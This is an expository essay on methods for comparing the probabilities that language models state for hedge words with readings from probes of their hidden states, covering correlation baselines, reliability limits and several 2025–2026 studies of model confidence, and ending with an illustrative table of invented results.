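Hedge words cover nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100%, so any measure that gets their order right will correlate strongly with any other. The human averages that Duan and colleagues compiled make this easy to check. Twelve of their phrases, from lowest to highest, are "almost impossible", "barely possible", "not likely", "not certain", "possible", "somewhat likely", "likely", "quite likely", "reasonably certain", "very likely", "almost certain" and "certain". The averages run from 8% to 96.2%. Here is how strongly three artificial scales correlate with them:

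| Artificial scale | Correlation with human averages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 | .99 |
| 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 144 | .93 |
| 0 for the five lowest phrases, 1 for the other seven | .88 |

The last scale doesn't distinguish "somewhat likely" from "certain", yet still reaches .88. A probe that detected only whether a phrase is above or below the middle would do equally well.

Shuffling the words only shows whether a measure does better than a random order. A stricter baseline predicts the model's stated numbers from each word's rank, from 1 to 12. If a probe predicts those numbers no better than the ranks do, the researcher has evidence that the hidden states and the answers share an order, but not that they share values. Testing only words with similar probabilities, such as "somewhat likely", "likely" and "quite likely", also makes the test harder.

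### How reliability limits a correlation

A low correlation can mislead too. If a measure gives different results each time, it can't correlate strongly with anything. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that would remain if the researcher could remove the random error. If *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the reliabilities of two measures, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

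If the stated numbers have a reliability of .9 and the probe has a reliability of .5, the observed correlation between them can't be expected to exceed √.45, or about .67. An observed correlation of .60 would then imply a true correlation of about .89.

Random error limits the correlation between answers and probe readings much more for changes between sentences than for differences between words. Suppose the true standard deviation is 25 points across words and 5 points across sentences, and a single answer has a random error of 10 points. The reliability is then 625/725 = .86 for words but only 25/125 = .20 for sentences. If the probe is equally noisy, even perfect agreement between the true sentence effects would produce a correlation of only .20. Averaging ten answers, and reducing the probe's error to match, raises this limit to .71.

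Measures of a model's confidence can be very unreliable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The three formats agreed poorly, with rank correlations of .126 between numbers and labels, −.069 between numbers and passing, and .247 between labels and passing. They would have agreed closely if they all measured the same thing well. One reason for the low correlations is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate.

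The correlation between the labels and a probe was .086. If the labels' reliability is roughly .247, we would expect even a perfect probe to correlate with them at no more than √.247, or about .50. The observed correlation is well below that, so the labels' unreliability alone probably doesn't explain why it is so low.

The way Ghosh and colleagues pooled their data may also have lowered the figure. They trained a separate probe for each model and set of questions to predict whether the model's repeated answers to a question would vary more than the median for that set. A probe's score therefore reflects how a question compares with others in its set, while the labels may also reflect how hard the whole set is. When they converted both measures to expected accuracy within each set, the pooled correlation rose to .83, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between sets. Neither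 .086 nor .83 shows how well the measures agree about individual questions.

### Quantities in hidden states and in answers

The closest psychophysical evidence comes from Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (March 2026). The paper studied quantities rather than hedge words, but it compared hidden states with judgements and then changed the hidden states to see whether the judgements changed too.

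Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can just tell 10 from 12 should be able to tell 100 from 120, but not 100 from 102. The proportion, here 20%, is the Weber fraction. The law fits a logarithmic inner scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

Cacioli put numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres into simple sentences, and tested mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The distances between hidden states fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of the two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation with the logarithmic pattern was .93 to .96 at the best layers, compared with .51 to .69 for the linear pattern.

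The models' answers were much less uniform. In the main task, a model chose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight":

| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, numbers in different formats | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Weber fraction for numbers (people: .10 to .25) | .201 | .529 |
| Correct, plain digits | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Correct, durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
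| Correct, distances | 49.7% | 50.0% |

Llama's Weber fraction is in the human range, although its 95% confidence interval is wide (.039 to .360). Mistral's is outside the human range, but this may reflect trouble with the task rather than with the sizes of the numbers. Mistral favoured one position, so it did no better than guessing at choosing the larger of two numbers written in digits, such as 47 and 83. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, had a Weber fraction of .179 with an even wider interval than Llama's.

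For durations and distances, both models answered at chance despite the orderly hidden states. But these items used mixed units, so a model had to compare, say, a year with 200 days. A check showed that hidden states for equal amounts in different units were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit in that case but didn't, which leaves open whether the models couldn't compare durations or only couldn't convert them. Hedge words and percentages could be like two units. A model might have an orderly arrangement of each without matching the words to the percentages.

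Cacioli changed Llama's hidden states along the direction that tracked the size of numbers. At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was fairly weak, this shifted the probability of a choice by .028 on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the effects were 2.9 and 2.3 times those of random directions.

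These results warrant some caution. Cacioli ran this test only after the planned version failed. That version had the models compare plain digits, which was too easy for any change to show. The direction also came from a probe with far more weights than data points, and the later layers may use size in a way that a shift along one straight line doesn't affect. Still, the best layer for mapping hedge words may not be the layer that affects the model's answers.

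### Do hidden states contain more than the answers?

Many researchers have asked whether a model's hidden states show that an answer is wrong when its output doesn't. These studies concern confidence in answers rather than the meanings of words, but their comparisons have flaws that would also affect measurements of hedge words.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 questions with right and wrong answers and calculated the average difference between the hidden states after right answers and those after wrong ones. They used this difference to choose among the options for new questions. On a set of science questions, five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored 9.7 to 32 percentage points higher than with a standard method based on token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.7% to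 80.4%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the models contain more information about correctness than their output reflects.

The standard method is a weak proxy for what a model would answer. It adds each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities of the resulting texts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and contrasts it with lettered scoring, which lists the options and takes the most probable letter. In cloze scoring, the prompt doesn't include the alternatives, and a common phrase can score highest just because it is common.

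The advantage disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers of its own to each trivia question and used the direction to pick one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most probable answer. A perfect choice among the five would have been correct 46.7% of the time. They attribute the loss of the advantage to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones used to find the direction, and they may be right.

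The 50 labelled examples also gave the direction an advantage. On TruthfulQA, a direction computed from the science questions gained only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, while one computed from TruthfulQA's own examples gained 38 to 45. Part of the larger gain may come from learning what the test counts as a correct answer.

Hidden states tend to improve predictions less in studies that compare them with stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted errors from the models' output. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by .0016 and .0040 for two models on one task, where it was already near its maximum, and by .0289 and .0596 on multiple-choice questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the question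 did.

Other evidence suggests that hidden states contain information missing from a model's answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes had a lower calibration error than stated confidence. But low calibration error is weak evidence of extra information, because a probe trained on labelled answers could achieve it by always predicting the average accuracy.

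A study of hedge words could easily repeat these mistakes. Suppose a model's stated numbers are all 5 points higher than people's, and a researcher trains a probe on people's averages. The probe will learn to correct the 5-point difference and so match people better than the stated numbers do, even if it finds no information missing from those numbers. A fair comparison would also adjust the stated numbers, by fitting a straight line from them to the human averages on the same training words.

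### Confidence in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several measures of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They use "internal" confidence to mean token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, not hidden states.

To find out how people understand a model's hedges, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write answers such as "I guess d" at several levels of confidence. For each of 560 answers, 7 to 10 native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability of being right that the model seemed to assign to its answer. The average width of these ranges was 22.6 points in English and varied by language from 21.6 in Italian to 29.0 in Hindi. They then fitted a beta distribution to each answer and used the results to assign distributions to new hedges.

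They then gave 23 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. The probability of the answer letter was the best-calibrated measure, followed by agreement among ten answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. But the ranking depends on the task. In a smaller test with five models and no options to choose from, hedges had a lower calibration error (.490) than token probabilities (.537).

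Asking for a hedge also changed the comparison measure, the letter probabilities. Their calibration error averaged .11 when the model gave only a letter, and .28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and included examples. Researchers comparing two measures have to check that obtaining one doesn't change the other.

Terranova and colleagues conclude that internal, verbalised and perceived confidence don't align. Their main evidence is that the measures differ in calibration, which tests agreement only indirectly. Two measures can have the same calibration error but disagree about nearly every question. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence, the probe and agreement among answers had calibration errors of .036, .037 and .043, although the raw stated values hardly correlated with the other two.

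The human ranges bear most directly on word meaning. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to the most confident. But each language had its own set of answers, so the wording may have differed in strength. The study also excluded people who gave a minimum below 40% to a confident answer or a maximum above 60% to an unconfident one. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove people with unusual interpretations and make the ranges look more uniform. The study didn't have the models assign probabilities to hedges, so it can't show whether those probabilities would differ from people's.

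### What a disagreement would show

If a probe gives 60% for "likely" and the model states 75%, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't say what it represents. The argument has four premises:

- The probe's 60% is the probability that the hidden states represent for the word.
- The model uses this information when it interprets the word.
- The prompt asks for the same probability and doesn't distort the answer.
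- The 15-point difference is too large to be measurement error.

A probe can predict its targets well and still measure something other than its name suggests, which is a problem for the first premise. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues more generally that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model need not represent that relation. The meaning of "likely" is different, since a model must represent it somehow to use the word, though not necessarily as a percentage.

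Miao and Ungar found that the relation between a model's directions for confidence and accuracy can depend on the prompt. When a Qwen model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the two directions had a cosine of up to +.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −.63. They take this as evidence that a model has accurate information about its chances that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Another reading is that the accuracy direction reflects how hard the question is, while the confidence direction reflects the number the model is about to write. For hedge words, the equivalent mistake would be to compare a probe for how plausible the event is with the number the model states for the word.

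The second premise fails if the probe finds information that the model doesn't use. This happened at some of the positions where Kumaran and colleagues probed for confidence ratings. Even the position from which the model began its answer had no measurable influence on the model's rating, although it affects the answer itself.

A badly placed measurement can undermine the third premise. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a standard confidence score that compares the probabilities of "True" and other tokens at a fixed point in the text. At that point, three Qwen3 models were instead about to write an answer letter on 387, 496 and 500 of 500 questions. The score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on these questions, but moving the measurement to a better position raised the AUROC by .129. A researcher could make the same mistake by reading the probabilities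 of numbers after a question about "likely" when the model was about to begin a sentence with "It". Rescaling the small probabilities left for numbers would then produce a distribution for an answer the model wasn't going to give.

Whether a gap between the probe's value and the stated number reflects a real disagreement depends on the errors of both measures. If the probe's value for a word has a standard error of 8 points and the stated number has a standard error of 3, the difference between them has a standard error of √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5. A gap of 15 points is less than two standard errors, and among twelve words, one gap that large would not be surprising by chance.

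The argument also assumes there is one probability to report. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models rate their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and separately measured confidence from token probabilities. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer. In one of the models, hidden states just before the answer contained more information than either measure, and the researchers describe both measures as partial readings of a richer internal state. If hedge words work similarly, a probe and an answer could reflect different parts of what the model has learned about "likely", and could therefore differ without either misreporting the other.

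*Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a related doubt about averages. In a common finding, a model's answers are right about 70% of the time and a probe's about 75%. These overall figures don't show which questions each gets right, so they don't establish that the model knows the truth but states something false in 5% of cases. Likewise, an average gap of 5 points over twelve hedge words could come from a small gap for every word or a large one for "possible" alone.

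### What an agreement would show

Suppose the probe and the stated number are both 70% for "likely", and they match for the other words too. This would show that the model draws all its answers from a single internal probability scale only if the two measures agree on more than how the words are ordered, the researcher's method didn't create the agreement, and separate sources couldn't have produced the same values.

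The artificial scales show that a correlation gives little support to the first of these. If a researcher trains the probe on the model's own stated numbers, much of the agreement between the probe and the model's answers comes from that training. Training the probe on percentages and testing it on hedge words avoids this problem.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that a model's answers and hidden states agree but draw on separate sources. A model may have learned from survey reports that "likely" means about 70%, and also learned from millions of ordinary sentences how probable "likely" events are. The two could match because the surveys and the sentences come from the same speakers. Agreement on "likely" is therefore weak evidence of a single scale, since nearly any way of learning the word would give about 70%.

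Agreement between a model's answers and its hidden states is better evidence that the two are linked when both differ from human usage in the same way. If a model states 51% for "possible", where people average about 40%, and a probe trained only on percentages also gives 51%, it is less plausible that both values come from ordinary usage. It would be stronger evidence still if the two values changed together from sentence to sentence, because no survey lists those changes.

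Even this wouldn't show that the same scale controls every kind of answer. When people rated hedge words directly and compared them in pairs, the two methods gave curves with similar shapes but different heights. In the small Qwen model that Mazzaccara and colleagues studied, the features that controlled "might" hardly affected numerical ratings. If a single scale controlled every kind of answer, one change to the hidden state should shift the stated number, the choices between phrases and the choice of words together.

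### Methods by words

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to apply several methods to the same words in the same model. The table gives invented results, in percent, for three hedge words and a control phrase whose meaning is known. The probe was trained only on numerical phrases and has been through the usual controls.

| Method | A 70% chance | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
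| Stated number, ordinary scale | 70 | 26 | 51 | 76 |
| Stated number, reversed scale, converted back | 70 | 19 | 41 | 69 |
| Point of equal choice against percentages | 70 | 20 | 42 | 70 |
| Probe | 70 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Stated number, ordinary scale, after raising the probe's reading by 10 | 80 | 36 | 61 | 86 |

The model's answers in the first row are higher than the probe's estimates, and the other rows suggest that the prompt causes this gap. The answers match the probe on a reversed scale and in paired comparisons, so the ordinary scale seems to add 6 to 11 points to the probabilities the model states for hedge words. The last row shows that the model uses the information the probe reads, since changing that information moves the answers by the predicted amount.

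Other explanations would leave different patterns:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The probe reads unused information | The last row is the same as the first |
| The ordinary prompt distorts the answer | The other prompts match the probe, and the last row moves |
| The probe measures something else | Its values change with the truth of the statement while the stated numbers stay the same |
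| Measurement error | The gaps change size or sign in a new set of sentences |
| A single scale | All methods match, even for words the model interprets unusually, and one change to the hidden state moves them all |

A real study could use the eleven words that Petridis and colleagues tested and nine percentages from 10% to 90%. With 20 sentences, each of the two rows of unaltered stated numbers would take 400 questions, or 2,000 with five repeats. Half the sentences should contain true statements and half false ones, to show whether the model's own opinion affects one method more than another. The researcher would also calculate every row separately for two random halves of the sentences. The correlation between the halves gives each method's reliability, which limits how strongly any two rows could be expected to correlate.
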